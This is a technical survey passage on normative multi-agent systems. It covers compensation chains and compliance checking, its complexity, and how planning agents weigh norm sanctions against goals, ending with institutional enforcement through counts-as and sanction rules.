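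FCL expresses remedies with a compensation operator, ⊗. In the chain *a* ⊗ *b* ⊗ *c*, the agent must do *a*. If it fails to, it must do *b* to compensate for the violation, and if it also fails to do *b*, it must do *c*. If it fails to do *c*, no remedy is left. In Governatori's example, a restaurant with permission to sell alcohol must display its licence, and must pay a fine if it doesn't.

Under the chain, the restaurant must first display the licence, and it owes the fine only if it violates that obligation. The choice "display the licence or pay a fine" would instead give it two equally good ways to comply.

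Governatori distinguishes compensatory duties, which require both an obligation and a failure to meet it, from conditional duties that don't require a violation. In Chisholm's puzzle about Jones and his neighbours, for example, Jones's duty not to tell them he is coming depends only on his staying at home. Interest on a late payment is compensatory. If non-payment alone triggered it, a customer with a valid dispute would owe interest even though the dispute rule permits them not to pay.

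A compensation can be a punishment or a second-best outcome. As an example of the latter, Governatori cites an Australian telecommunications code under which companies must resolve complaints fairly and escalate them if the customer asks. A compensation can have its own compensation, and by default he treats fulfilling the later one as making up for all the earlier breaches. He also mentions a stricter version, in which compensating for a failed compensation does not make up for the original breach.

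### Kinds of obligation

Whether an agent has broken an obligation depends on when the obligation was in force. Hashmi, Governatori and Wynn (2016), in *Normative requirements for regulatory compliance*, classify obligations on this basis, and Governatori defines the same classes over runs. He assigns to each step of a run the set of statements that are true after it and the set of obligations in force at it. In the table, *n* is the first step at which the obligation is in force and *m* is the last.

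| Kind | In force | A run violates it if the required condition is | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctual | At step *n* only | false at *n* | Acknowledge a telephone complaint immediately |
| Maintenance | From *n* to *m* | false at any step from *n* to *m* | Take no credit action over a disputed sum while the complaint is open |
| Achievement, non-preemptive | From *n* to *m* | false at every step from *n* to *m* | Acknowledge an emailed complaint within two working days |
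| Achievement, preemptive | From *n* to *m* | false at every step up to *m*, including those before *n* | Report a movement of cash before it takes place |

The last example comes from Australia's 2006 law against money laundering, and the others come from the telecommunications code. A prohibition is usually a maintenance obligation, since the agent has to refrain for as long as the prohibition is in force.

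A preemptive obligation can be met before it takes effect, while a non-preemptive one cannot. Nobody can acknowledge a complaint before receiving it, but a report on a cash shipment may arrive well in advance. The definitions reflect this difference only if the modeller chooses the statements carefully. In Governatori's checking method, the effects of a task stay true until a later task reverses them. If a restaurant paid a fine last year and "fine paid" is still true, a new duty to pay a fine counts as already met, even if it is non-preemptive. The modeller can avoid this by using a statement that is true only at the step where the payment happens, or a separate statement for each fine.

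An obligation is *perdurant* if it stays in force after the agent misses the deadline, and *non-perdurant* if it lapses. The telecommunications company's duty to acknowledge a complaint is perdurant because the company must still do so after missing the two-day limit. Governatori's formal definition mistakenly counts a perdurant obligation as violated if the agent hasn't yet complied by some step strictly between *n* and *m*. Since any step in that interval will do, almost any delay becomes a violation. The definition needs a separate, fixed point for the deadline.

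An obligation is *compensable* if the norms prescribe at least one remedy for its breach and those remedies come into force in the run. A run compensates for the breach if it fulfils each remedy or compensates in turn for violating it.

### One invoice, three runs

A checker works on an annotated process. The process consists of tasks joined in sequence, as alternatives or in parallel, and each way of carrying it out is a run. An agent's branching plan has the same form, with actions as the tasks. Someone annotates each task with its effects. Regorous, the checker that Governatori describes, generates every run and goes through each one task by task:

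1. It adds the task's effects to the state and deletes any earlier effect that contradicts them.
2. It applies the FCL rules to the new state to find which obligations come into force.
3. It adds the obligations carried over from the previous task.
4. It marks each obligation as fulfilled, violated or pending, and checks whether the run has compensated for the violations.

For example, a customer receives an invoice for $1,000 and has to pay within 7 days, or else pay with 10% interest within another 7. The rule is

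invoice received ⇒ pay $1,000 by day 7 ⊗ pay $1,100 by day 14.

Both duties are non-preemptive achievement obligations that lapse when violated. The end of a deadline appears as an event in the run so the checker can react to it.

| Run | Event | In force afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | Day 0: invoice arrives | Pay $1,000 by day 7 | Pending |
| | Day 5: customer pays $1,000 | Nothing | Fulfilled |
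| Late with interest | Day 0: invoice arrives | Pay $1,000 by day 7 | Pending |
| | Day 7 ends | Pay $1,100 by day 14 | $1,000 duty violated |
| | Day 10: customer pays $1,100 | Nothing | Violation compensated |
| Late without interest | Day 0: invoice arrives | Pay $1,000 by day 7 | Pending |
| | Day 7 ends | Pay $1,100 by day 14 | $1,000 duty violated |
| | Day 10: customer pays $1,000 | Pay $1,100 by day 14 | Pending |
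| | Day 14 ends | Nothing | $1,100 duty violated, no remedy left |

The on-time run is fully compliant, the run with interest is compliant through compensation, and the run without interest is non-compliant. Governatori calls a run like the one with interest "weakly compliant", but he also uses the term for a process with at least one compliant run. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues use it for an agent that may halt rather than break a norm.

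The amounts depend on the class of the obligation. If the duty to pay $1,000 were perdurant, it would remain in force after day 7, and the customer would owe $1,000 plus the $1,100 remedy, or $2,100 in all. The remedy in that case should be $100. The checker treats "$1,100 paid" as a label and doesn't do the arithmetic, so a customer who pays $1,000 on day 10 and the other $100 on day 12 fails the check unless another rule adds the payments together.

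In the third run, the customer disputes the invoice on day 3 and the arbitrator hasn't decided by day 14. The dispute rule removes the obligation to pay, so the customer has violated nothing and owes no interest. The norms also have to end the obligation that has been in force since day 0, because the checker would otherwise carry it forward. FCL has mechanisms for terminating obligations.

Governatori counts a process as compliant if all its runs comply, with or without compensation. A purchasing agent whose plan allows only the first two runs therefore passes. It also passes if it always pays late with interest, because the check doesn't distinguish accidental from deliberate breaches of the deadline, though the difference might well matter to the supplier.

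### The cost of checking every run

*Business Process Regulatory Compliance is Hard* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen, 2015) proves that checking compliance can become infeasible even for simple processes. These processes have no loops, and their parallel and alternative branches are properly nested. The paper cites a count in which 406 of 604 reference models from the software company SAP have this form and another 78 can be converted to it. The obligations are conditional and have deadlines but no compensations.

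A process is *fully compliant* if every run obeys the norms, *partially compliant* if at least one does, and *non-compliant* if none does.

Deciding partial compliance is NP-complete. A given compliant run is quick to verify, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Deciding full compliance is coNP-complete. A single non-compliant run refutes it, but no known method quickly rules out such runs in every case. Deciding non-compliance is also coNP-complete.

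The proof for partial compliance starts from the Hamiltonian path problem, which is to decide whether a route along one-way roads can visit every town exactly once. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues turn each town into a task and put all the tasks in parallel, so each run visits every town once in some order. Wherever no road leads from one town to another, they add a punctual obligation that the second must not come straight after the first. A run then obeys the norms exactly when it follows existing roads, so a fast compliance checker would also solve the route problem quickly.

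The reduction for full compliance starts from the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is true for all values of its variables. Each variable becomes a choice between two tasks, one that makes it true and one that makes it false. A final task triggers a single obligation, that the formula be true. The process is fully compliant exactly when the formula is true for every combination of choices.

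The difficulty therefore comes from the number of runs. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues check a single run in polynomial time, but ten parallel tasks can run in 3,628,800 orders. Their proof leaves out loops and compensations, so the general problem is at least as hard. A separate paper, *Towards an Abstract Framework for Compliance* by Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen, addresses the narrower case of a process and a single obligation with a chain of compensations, which is the form of the invoice rule.

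These results concern the worst case. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and colleagues write in *Efficient Full Compliance Checking of Concurrent Components for Business Process Models* that real process models are usually simple enough to check by brute force, except where computing power is scarce, as on a blockchain.

In May and June 2012, Governatori and his collaborators tested Regorous on the complaint-handling section of the new Australian telecommunications code, working with a company subject to the code. They translated about 100 clauses by hand into 176 rules, including 33 that defined terms. The rules contained 90 distinct achievement obligations, 11 maintenance obligations and 5 punctual ones. The company had no formal process models, so its experts helped draw them.

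Regorous found several places where the existing processes broke the new code. The company already knew about some of them, and its analysts confirmed others they hadn't noticed. The team then corrected the processes and added new ones that the code required, which gave six models. Five took seconds to check. The largest, with 41 tasks and 12 decision points, took about 40 seconds on a laptop. Its eleven two-way choices and one three-way choice allow at most 6,144 combinations, ignoring loops, so brute force was enough.

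This trial is good evidence that the method can handle a real regulation, but weaker evidence that the answers are right, because the tool's developers ran the trial themselves and Governatori gives no figure for breaches that Regorous missed. A forty-second check is also a bigger problem for an agent that has to recheck its plan after every surprise than for a designer who checks once.

### Exceptions without a ranking

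Two systems from 2025 compute exceptions without a superiority relation. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) uses answer set programming, in which a program's solutions are sets of statements that fit all its rules. In this language, strong negation requires proof that a statement is false, while default negation, written *not*, requires only a failure to prove it true. "Birds fly" becomes a rule that a bird flies if the program can't prove it is an exception, and another rule makes penguins exceptions. The payment rule could take the same form, with a disputed invoice as an exception unless the arbitrator has rejected the dispute. The program would then check for exceptions instead of comparing attacking rules.

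Gupta and colleagues represent an obligation as a constraint that discards solutions. "If an invoice has arrived, the customer must pay" becomes a ban on any solution that contains the invoice but not the payment. They apply the ban to the worlds that the norm treats as acceptable, not to the actual one, so it doesn't imply that invoiced customers always pay. If a programmer applies the ban to the actual world and an invoiced customer hasn't paid, the program has no solution, and the breach becomes the contradiction that Governatori wanted to avoid. Gupta and colleagues also show how a program can include or exclude norms selectively, which is another way to avoid the contradiction.

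Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, attach to each norm a list of what must follow from the premises and a list of what must not. One example is the Jewish norm that a man who prays ought to wear tefillin, unless it is night. Each step of a derivation carries these lists, so a checker can test the step locally, without searching the other norms for an attacker.

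The two logics also treat unresolved conflicts differently. Suppose a court order freezes all payments to the supplier, and nobody has ranked it against the payment rule. Defeasible logic derives neither a duty to pay nor a duty not to, so an agent relying on it sees no obligation and may do either. Piazza and Sabatini's logic is *credulous*, meaning that it accepts a conclusion if at least one consistent way of applying the norms supports it. It would accept each of the two duties, though not both together. Piazza and Sabatini argue that a sceptical approach excludes viable obligations too early. The credulous answer helps the purchasing agent by revealing the conflict, but the agent still has to choose whether to pay.

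### Where the priorities come from

Critics can object that defeasible logic leaves the hardest part, ranking the rules, to its users. The logic determines what follows from a ranking, but someone has to decide that the dispute rule overrides the payment rule, and a wrong or missing entry changes what the agent must do without warning.

Other formalisms also need information about which rules take priority. To translate his example privacy act into temporal logic, Governatori has to specify which formulas override which, then add the negation of each exception's condition to the rule it overrides. In the 2025 systems, whoever writes the norms writes the exceptions into them. A separate ranking at least leaves the original rule unchanged when a new exception is added.

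The texts also supply many of the priorities. Van der Torre's principle of preferring the more specific obligation often determines which rule has priority from the rules' conditions alone. For example, a disputed invoice is a special case of an invoice, so the dispute rule should override the general one. Lawyers have further principles, such as preferring a later law to an earlier one and a higher authority to a lower one. In the telecommunications trial, the 176 rules needed only 7 entries in the superiority relation.

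That figure probably overstates how well the method works, since the rules came from one section of a single code, which its drafters had good reason to keep coherent. The payment rule and the court's freezing order come from different authorities, and neither is a special case of the other. A court order presumably outranks a private contract, but an agent can't learn that from the conditions of the two rules, so someone has to add that ranking.

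## Norms as costs weighed in choosing a plan

A ranking of rules determines which obligations are in force, but an agent may still have good reason to break one of them. *Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) gives the example of a researcher who has agreed to review papers for a conference. Reviewers who miss the deadline are blacklisted. If a family emergency comes up, it may be rational for the researcher to deal with it, miss the deadline and accept the blacklisting.

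The designs in this section allow an agent to break a norm when it would lose more by obeying it than from the sanction. Under van Riemsdijk and colleagues' semantics, an agent could not make this choice, because it either obeys its norms or stops. To make it, an agent needs a scale for comparing its goals with its sanctions, and a way to work out which norms each plan would break.

### N-2APL: goals and sanctions in one ranking

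N-2APL is a language for programming BDI agents, based on an earlier language called 2APL. It assumes that an organisation monitors the agents, tells each one which norms apply to it, and imposes the sanctions (the next section covers such organisations). The organisation sends two kinds of message:

- *obligation(agent, o, d, s)*: bring about *o* before deadline *d*, or incur sanction *s*.
- *prohibition(agent, p, s)*: don't bring about *p*, and incur *s* each time you do.

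The agent adds an obligation to its goals as the goal *o* with deadline *d*. It stores prohibitions separately and checks its plans against them. Each norm's priority is how important it is to this agent to avoid the sanction for violating that norm. The agent attaches no value to the obliged state itself.

The programmer supplies a single ranking of goals and sanctions. A "social" agent ranks all its obligations above its own goals, and a "selfish" agent does the reverse. The ranking is ordinal, so achieving one higher-ranked goal is always better than achieving any number of lower-ranked ones, and three small sanctions can't add up to a large one.

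The programmer also writes rules that propose plans. Each rule specifies a goal, a condition on the agent's beliefs, a plan, and the time the plan takes, which Alechina and colleagues assume is fixed and known in advance. A plan is *atomic* if it can't overlap with another atomic plan, for instance because both need the agent's full attention. Non-atomic plans can overlap with any plan. A plan breaks a prohibition on *p* if *p* is among the effects of its actions.

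A set of plans is *feasible* if every plan can finish by its deadline, no two atomic plans overlap, and no atomic plan interrupts another that is already running. When a rule proposes a new plan, the scheduler rebuilds the schedule:

1. It takes the plans in descending order of priority.
2. It rejects a plan that would break a prohibition with a higher priority than the plan's own.
3. It starts a non-atomic plan immediately if the plan can finish by its deadline.
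4. It inserts an atomic plan among those already accepted, in order of deadline, and moves plans with later deadlines back to make room. It keeps the new plan only if all of them still finish on time.

For example, suppose the search robot is idle at minute 0 and has the following goals and norms.

| Rank | Goal or norm | Minutes needed | Deadline (minute) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal: carry medicine to a trapped person (atomic) | 30 | 60 | Minutes 20 to 50 |
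| 2 | Obligation: survey room 4 (atomic) | 20 | 25 | Minutes 0 to 20 |
| 3 | Obligation: survey room 7 (atomic) | 20 | 55 | Rejected |
| 4 | Goal: fetch a spare battery (atomic) | 10 | 65 | Minutes 50 to 60 |
| 5 | Obligation: radio a report (non-atomic) | 5 | 10 | Minutes 0 to 5 |
| 6 | Prohibition: do not enter the smoky corridor | | | |
| 7 | Goal: take photographs inside the corridor (atomic) | 5 | 120 | Rejected |

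The scheduler starts by placing the medicine at minute 0. Room 4 has an earlier deadline, so it goes before the medicine and delays it to minute 20, which is still early enough. Room 7 would go between them and delay the medicine's arrival until minute 70, ten minutes late. The scheduler therefore rejects room 7, and the robot accepts the sanction for not surveying it. The battery matters less than room 7, but it fits in after the medicine. The robot also has time for the photographs, but it skips them because the prohibition outranks them. If the medicine's route had led through the corridor, the robot would have entered and accepted that sanction too, because the medicine outranks the prohibition.

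The order of the sanctions determines which norm the robot breaks. If the penalty for missing room 7 had ranked above the penalty for missing room 4, the scheduler would have kept room 7 and rejected room 4.

Implementers will have to fix two mistakes in the published pseudocode. When the scheduler tries room 7, it moves the medicine delivery to minute 40 and doesn't move it back after rejecting room 7. The robot would then deliver the medicine late even though the schedule had passed the check. The pseudocode also always assigns the current moment to an atomic plan that is already running, even if it has just assigned that moment to a more important plan. Both plans would then start at the same time.

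### What the rationality proof guarantees

Alechina and colleagues call an agent *perfectly norm-aware rational* if it commits to an optimal set of plans. If priorities are numbers, the optimal set is the feasible one with the highest total priority. Finding it is NP-complete. When all the deadlines are the same, the task becomes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit in a limited space.

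They therefore prove a weaker property, that the agent always commits to a *preference-maximal* set. Such a set is feasible, and each plan left out of it meets at least one of three conditions:

- The plan could not finish by its deadline even on its own.
- It does not fit together with some accepted plans of equal or higher priority.
- It would break a prohibition of equal or higher priority.

The scheduler finds such a set in time quadratic in the number of plans, but the set may be a poor one. Suppose three atomic plans are equally important, and the first conflicts with the other two, which are compatible with each other. An agent that commits only to the first is rational in this sense, even though it could have carried out the other two.

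The definition is also weaker than the algorithm. It restricts which plans the agent may leave out, but it doesn't forbid including a plan that breaks a higher-ranked prohibition. A robot that added the photographs to its schedule would satisfy the definition, but step 2 of the scheduler prevents this.

Several restrictions in the language keep the scheduling fast. If a prohibition could expire at a set time, for example, the agent would have to consider delaying plans until it expired. Alechina and colleagues show that the resulting problem is equivalent to a scheduling problem for which no efficient method is known. They prove similar results for plans that contain atomic parts and for agents that can't carry out external actions in parallel.

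### Adjusting a plan instead of dropping it

N-2APL accepts or rejects a plan as a whole. Meneguzzi and Luck's 2009 technique, which extends the agent language AgentSpeak(L), also works on whole plans, by adding and suppressing them. Alechina and colleagues point out that the technique assumes norms don't conflict, and doesn't account for sanctions or for scheduling plans to meet deadlines.

Suppressing a whole plan can be wasteful if only some ways of carrying it out are forbidden. Meneguzzi and Luck returned to this problem with Rodrigues and others in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* (2015). The paper presents ν-BDI, in which norms restrict the values that an agent may give to the variables in a plan's steps.

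Their example is a flood. When the water in a high-risk area *X* reaches a medium level, the agent's plan is to isolate *X*, evacuate everyone from *X* to *Y*, and deploy emergency services from *Z* to *X*. *Y* and *Z* must be areas that are not high-risk, and *Z* must have a higher number than *Y*. There are two norms:

- It is forbidden to evacuate people to *Y* while *Y* is unsafe.
- Once a high-risk area *X* is clear of people, it is obligatory to deploy emergency services to it from an area numbered between *X* + 1 and *X* + 3, until *X* is secured.

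An *abstract norm* has a condition that activates it, a condition that ends it, and possibly a constraint on its variables. Whenever its beliefs change, the agent creates a *specific norm* for each set of values that makes an activation condition true, and deletes the specific norms that have ended. A prohibition applies to every value that meets its constraint, whereas an obligation needs only one such value. One abstract norm can therefore cover any number of areas.

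Suppose area 1 floods and areas 2 to 5 are not high-risk. The plan then allows six pairs of values for *Y* and *Z*. According to the paper's definition of the actions, isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe, so the three pairs that evacuate people to area 2 break the prohibition. Of the other three, two deploy emergency services from area 5, which is too far away. The remaining pair, which evacuates people to area 3 and deploys emergency services from area 4, obeys both norms. An agent that suppressed the whole plan would miss this option.

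The prohibition on area 2 comes into force only after the plan's first step, so checking the plan against the norms in force at the start would miss the problem. ν-BDI computes what the agent will believe after each step and can update the norms accordingly. This relies on every action having its intended effects. Meneguzzi and colleagues assume this because existing BDI architectures don't model unexpected failures, but a real evacuation often won't go as planned.

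ν-BDI lets an agent break norms selectively and incrementally if it can't achieve its goal otherwise. The agent decides which norms to follow based on utility.

### Adding up utilities

In *Acting on Norm Constrained Plans*, Oren, Vasconcelos and colleagues also restrict the variables in a plan's steps, but they give norms an unusual meaning. An obligation restricts how the agent may perform an action without requiring the agent to perform it. For example, an obligation may require any refugee camp to be in a particular place. A permission is an exception to an obligation or prohibition.

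A plan is a tree of actions in which some branches must all be carried out and others are alternatives. To set up a refugee camp, an agent must gather intelligence about the site, clear it (or pay someone else to), and build the camp and its roads. Each action can add or remove norms. Suppose gathering intelligence triggers norm 1 at any site, and also triggers norm 2 at one particular site and norm 3 at another. An agent that hasn't yet chosen a site has to consider three possible futures, with norm 1 alone, norms 1 and 2, or norms 1 and 3.

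The algorithm finds these futures by checking every combination of the rules that might apply. It keeps a combination if the conditions under which exactly those rules would apply can all be true together. Ten such rules give 1,024 combinations for a single action, so the method could become slow when many norms depend on details the agent has not yet settled.

The agent then looks for the restrictions on its actions that give the highest utility. A completed plan has a basic utility, and each action has a cost. Obeying an obligation or prohibition adds utility, and breaking one subtracts it. Using a permission also has a cost. For example, an agent allowed to build a camp further away than usual might lose some of the community's trust. Because these values are numbers rather than ranks, several small gains can outweigh one large sanction.

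### Building plans with the norms in view

The designs so far start from plans written in advance. A planner instead builds plans from individual actions, which lets norms influence a plan while it is being built. Panagiotidi (2014), in *Introducing Norms into Practical Reasoning Agents*, does this by reducing deontic norms to temporal formulas and translating them into a form that a planner can use. The norms then restrict the runs that the planner considers.

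Panagiotidi implements this in two ways. One gives the planner constraints on the whole path, and the other writes the norms into the planner's description of the domain. With the second method, the robot's reporting norm could become an extra fact, much like the *waiting* atom, and the planner could attach a cost to leaving a room while that fact is true. She tests both methods on a scenario based on traffic laws and connects them to 2APL agents.

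An earlier version from 2012, by Panagiotidi, Vázquez-Salceda and Dignum, used the existing planner Metric-FF and a linear cost function to decide whether to comply with each norm. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, by Zohreh Shams and colleagues, criticises this version for checking the norms after every action, which makes planning require a lot of computation, and for computing utility one step at a time. Shams and colleagues compare whole plans instead.

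Their planning problem has five parts:

- a set of facts that can be true or false;
- the facts that are true at the start;
- actions, each with preconditions, effects and a duration;
- goals, each with a value;
- norms, each with a triggering action, a required or forbidden action, a time limit and a penalty.

A plan is a list of actions with starting times. The preconditions of each action must stay true until it ends, conflicting actions must not overlap, and the plan must achieve at least one goal. It may break any number of norms. Its utility is

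(sum of the values of the goals achieved) − (sum of the penalties for the norms violated).

The agent may choose any plan with the highest utility. Since the formula covers the whole plan, this agent could avoid the dead end where the robot with the low battery got stuck. A plan that led there would lose the value of any goals the robot could then no longer reach, and a plan that charged the battery first would score higher.

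Shams and colleagues write this as an answer set program. The program may start any action at any time step, and its constraints discard sequences that aren't plans. When an action triggers a norm, the program adds a temporary fact that lasts until the agent obeys or breaks the norm. A final instruction selects the solutions with the highest utility. They prove that the program's solutions correspond exactly to the plans, up to a maximum length that the user has to find by experiment.

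In their example, an agent plans the response to an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a survivors' camp is worth 18. Starting to build a shelter within 3 time units of detecting a shock costs 5, and failing to stop the water supply within 2 time units of detecting poison costs 10. The paper compares three plans:

| Plan | Goals achieved | Violations | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
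| 1 | Hospital | None | 25 |
| 2 | Hospital and camp | Shelter norm, twice | 25 + 18 − 5 − 5 = 33 |
| 3 | Hospital and camp | None | 25 + 18 = 43 |

The agent chooses plan 3. If plan 3 were unavailable, it would choose plan 2 and break the shelter norm twice, because the camp is worth more than the two penalties combined.

However, these figures depend on a difference between the paper's formal description and its program. In the formal description, nobody can build a shelter while a shock is detected. But the area must be evacuated first, evacuation requires a detected shock, and no action ends the detection. The shelter therefore can't be built, and no plan can score more than 25. The program finds plans 2 and 3 because it omits the precondition that no shock is detected.

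The definition of achieving a goal is also lenient, since the goal's conditions need to be true together in only one state. The agent gets the full 25 for a hospital that has medics, medicine and water for a single time unit, even if the agent then shuts off the water. Someone planning for real patients would want the hospital to stay open. The program also has a smaller pitfall because it sums distinct values. Under the usual rules for such sums, two goals worth 25 each would add only 25 to the total unless the program listed each goal's name beside its value.

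### Permitted, forbidden and unmentioned actions

Shams and colleagues treat everything as permitted unless a norm forbids it. The Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL), which Gelfond and Lobo designed in 2008, makes a finer distinction. A policy in AOPL states which actions are permitted or not permitted, and which the agent must or need not perform. Like the rules in Governatori's language, its statements can have exceptions and priorities. In any given state, an unambiguous policy puts each action into one of three classes:

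- *strongly compliant*: the policy implies that the action is permitted;
- *non-compliant*: the policy implies that it is not permitted;
- *underspecified*: the policy implies neither.

For example, a policy might permit the search robot to enter rooms the fire crew has checked and forbid it to enter burning rooms. If the policy doesn't mention the basement, going there is underspecified. A cautious robot might prefer a longer route through checked rooms, even though the basement route would break no rule.

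AOPL doesn't assume that "not permitted" means the same as "obliged not to". A policy can therefore both require an action and not permit it, unless it includes rules that connect obligation and permission.

Meyer and Inclezan used AOPL in APIA, a 2021 architecture for policy-aware agents that have intentions. In 2023 Harders and Inclezan added *behaviour modes*, which are different attitudes to compliance. A Safe agent performs no forbidden actions and chooses the plan with the highest percentage of explicitly permitted actions. A Normal agent also avoids forbidden actions but looks for the shortest plan first. A Risky agent looks for the shortest plan and ignores the policy.

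The Safe agent's percentage is an odd measure of caution. A plan with three permitted actions and one underspecified action scores 75%. Adding four pointless permitted actions raises the score to 87.5%, although the agent still performs the underspecified action. The Risky agent has a more serious problem, because it treats a slightly illegal plan and a very dangerous one as equally good if they have the same number of steps.

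### Penalties for breaking a policy

Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, add penalties to AOPL so that an agent can distinguish between such plans. They mistakenly describe Alechina and colleagues' 2012 agents and Oren and colleagues' agents as always compliant, but both can choose to break norms. Tummala and Inclezan's framework gives each rule a label and a number of penalty points, which may depend on how serious the breach is. For example, where the speed limit is below 55 mph, the speeding rule applies to cars going more than 5 mph over it. The penalty is 1 point for less than 10 mph over the limit, 2 points for 10 to 19 mph over, and 3 points for anything more.

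The planner determines which rules apply at each step. It adds a penalty whenever the agent performs an action that is not permitted, omits an obligatory action, or performs an action it is obliged to avoid. An action that breaks two rules incurs both penalties, and the program records which rule caused each one. The planner also adds up the time the actions take.

The modes now differ in which of these totals the agent minimises first. In non-emergency mode, it minimises the penalty and uses time to choose between plans with equal penalties. In emergency mode, it minimises time first.

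In one scenario, a self-driving car has to cross a small town where a school bus has stopped on one of the roads. The emergency plan takes 30 time units and incurs 15 points, for entering a "Do not enter" street and speeding on all four roads. The non-emergency plan takes 67 time units and incurs no points. It uses a different route and waits for the bus.

Tummala and Inclezan compare their framework with the 2023 one in two domains. In the Rooms domain, an agent moves through nine rooms with locked doors, fires and contamination. The Traffic Norms domain has fourteen locations and eleven policy rules, and the planner must choose a speed for each road as well as a route. They measure planning time, averaged over ten runs, and the number of steps in the plan. The table gives the range of planning times, in seconds, across scenarios and modes. The last column is for a later version that ignores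 rules about actions the agent can't physically perform at that moment.

| Domain | Scenarios | 2023 framework | With penalties | With penalties, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms | 14 | 2.3–3.4 | 0.2–0.4 | Not reported |
| Traffic, six speeds | 10 | 0.6–1.8 | 3.6–5.5 | 2.6–3.4 |
| Traffic, eleven speeds | 3 | 0.6–1.2 | 12.6–18.6 | 4.5–6.0 |

In the Rooms domain, the new framework is about ten times faster and finds plans of the same length in every scenario. Tummala and Inclezan think the older framework is slower there because it computes more complicated measures, such as percentages. In the traffic domain, the new framework is slower because it does more computation to choose speeds. The older one ignores time, so even a Normal agent may drive at 5 mph where the limit is 25. A planning time of three to six seconds may be acceptable for a trip, but it is too slow for a car that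 has to react to a pedestrian.

The paper's evidence for better plans comes from comparing examples. In one, the car has to pass a crossing with pedestrians on it. The older Risky agent drives through without stopping. The new agent stops, even in emergency mode, but it approaches the crossing at 85 mph on a road with a 25 mph limit. Only failing to stop for pedestrians counts as endangering them, and the speeding penalty never exceeds 3 points, so driving 60 mph over the limit is penalized no more than driving 20 mph over it. Tummala and Inclezan say that experts in ethics and traffic regulation should set the real penalties, and the example shows how much the agent's behavior would depend on those penalties.

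### When a sanction becomes a fee

If an agent breaks a prohibition whenever it would lose less from the sanction than from obeying, the prohibition works like a fee. A rule against driving through a crossing then means "you may drive through the crossing for 3 points". The people who wrote the rule didn't mean this, and the points don't compensate the pedestrians on the crossing.

This objection applies most strongly to Shams and colleagues' model. It lists the norms that each plan violates, but the choice between plans depends only on total utility. Raising a penalty makes a breach less attractive, but sufficiently valuable goals will always outweigh the penalty. Panagiotidi and colleagues' 2012 planner has the same problem to the extent that its cost function lets gains offset violations.

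Oren and colleagues could distinguish a fee from a fine, because their agent can incur a cost either for using a permission or for breaking a norm. But their cost function puts the permissions used and the norms broken into the same set, so the agent has no reason to prefer the permission when the two costs are equal. Their reward for compliance gives the agent an additional reason to obey, but only by making violation relatively more costly.

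N-2APL ranks goals and norms ordinally, so no number of lower-ranked goals can justify breaking a higher-ranked norm. A social agent therefore never gives up an obligation for the sake of its own goals. But a single goal ranked above a norm always justifies breaking it, however small the benefit. The agent also complies only to avoid the sanction, so it would have no reason to comply if it expected nobody to notice a breach. In ν-BDI, an agent violates norms only when it can't otherwise achieve its goal, though an agent with ambitious goals may still violate them often.

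Tummala and Inclezan answer the objection most directly. They give the rules about pedestrians and school buses a special high penalty, such as 50 points, and add a constraint that discards every plan that incurs it. The agent can then break a speed limit in an emergency but can't drive through people on a crossing to save time.

Such a constraint brings back a difficulty from the temporal semantics, because if every available plan endangers somebody, the agent has no plan. For these cases, Tummala and Inclezan suggest replacing the constraint with an instruction to minimise harmful actions before considering time or other penalties. The agent can then always act, and it never accepts additional harm to save time. But it adds up the harm to different people and chooses the smallest total, and the people who control it must decide beforehand whether to allow that.

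## Norms as rules enforced by an institution

An N-2APL agent obeys a norm to avoid the sanction, so somebody has to detect violations and impose it. In an open system, where agents from different owners come and go, nobody can inspect the agents' plans or rely on their designers to have built the norms in. Outsiders can observe only the agents' effects on their shared environment. Norms can therefore be defined in terms of the observable states of that environment and enforced by an institution outside the agents.

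In *A Framework for Programming Norm-Aware Multi-Agent Systems*, Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues compare programming a norm into agents with monitoring compliance from outside. For example, a self-driving car may have the speed limit in its own program, or road cameras may register cars that exceed it. They argue that if the limit exists only inside the cars, it is unclear how to cope with a car that breaks it, because nothing else detects the breach or compensates for it.

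An institution can regiment a norm, which makes violations impossible, or enforce it, which means responding after a violation. For example, a railway station can install gates, or it can leave the platform open and fine people without tickets. Gates also stop people who need to be on the platform for a good reason the designer didn't foresee. Fines let passengers choose whether to comply, but they work only if the station can detect who has no ticket. Regimentation isn't always possible. Dybalova and colleagues point out that an institution can't regiment the speed limit on a motorway, since speed bumps are not a realistic option there.

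### From an action to a fine

In *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics* (2008), Dastani, Grossi and colleagues designed a programming language for institutions that enforce norms. They wanted it to support both regimentation, which makes violations impossible, and sanctions, which respond to violations after they occur. An earlier platform, AMELI, could only regiment norms, and another, S-MOISE+, allowed violations but had no built-in response to them.

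The language separates brute facts, such as "the passenger is on the platform", from institutional facts, such as "a violation has occurred". The philosopher John Searle's account of social reality supplies the link between them, which is that one thing counts as another in a given institution. Besides the agents, a program lists the brute facts at the start, the effects of each action, and two sets of rules. Counts-as rules derive institutional facts, and sanction rules turn violations back into brute facts. The example program models a station with one passenger:

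- Effects: *enter* puts the passenger on the platform, *buy* provides a ticket, and *embark* moves the passenger from the platform to the train.
- Counts-as rule: on the platform without a ticket ⇒ *viol1*
- Counts-as rule: on the train without a ticket ⇒ *viol⊥*
- Sanction rule: *viol1* ⇒ fined 10 euros

The atom *viol⊥* is reserved for regimentation. When an agent attempts an action whose precondition holds, the semantics computes the next state as follows:

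1. It updates the brute facts with the action's effects.
2. It discards the old institutional facts and applies the counts-as rules to the new brute facts until nothing more follows.
3. If the result includes *viol⊥*, the action cannot take place.
4. Otherwise it applies the sanction rules and adds the sanctions to the brute facts. If this would produce a contradiction, the action cannot take place either.

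Suppose the passenger starts outside, with no ticket.

| Attempted action | Institutional facts derived | Brute facts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| enter | *viol1* | On the platform, no ticket, fined |
| embark | *viol⊥*, so the action is impossible | Unchanged |
| buy | None | On the platform, ticket, fined |
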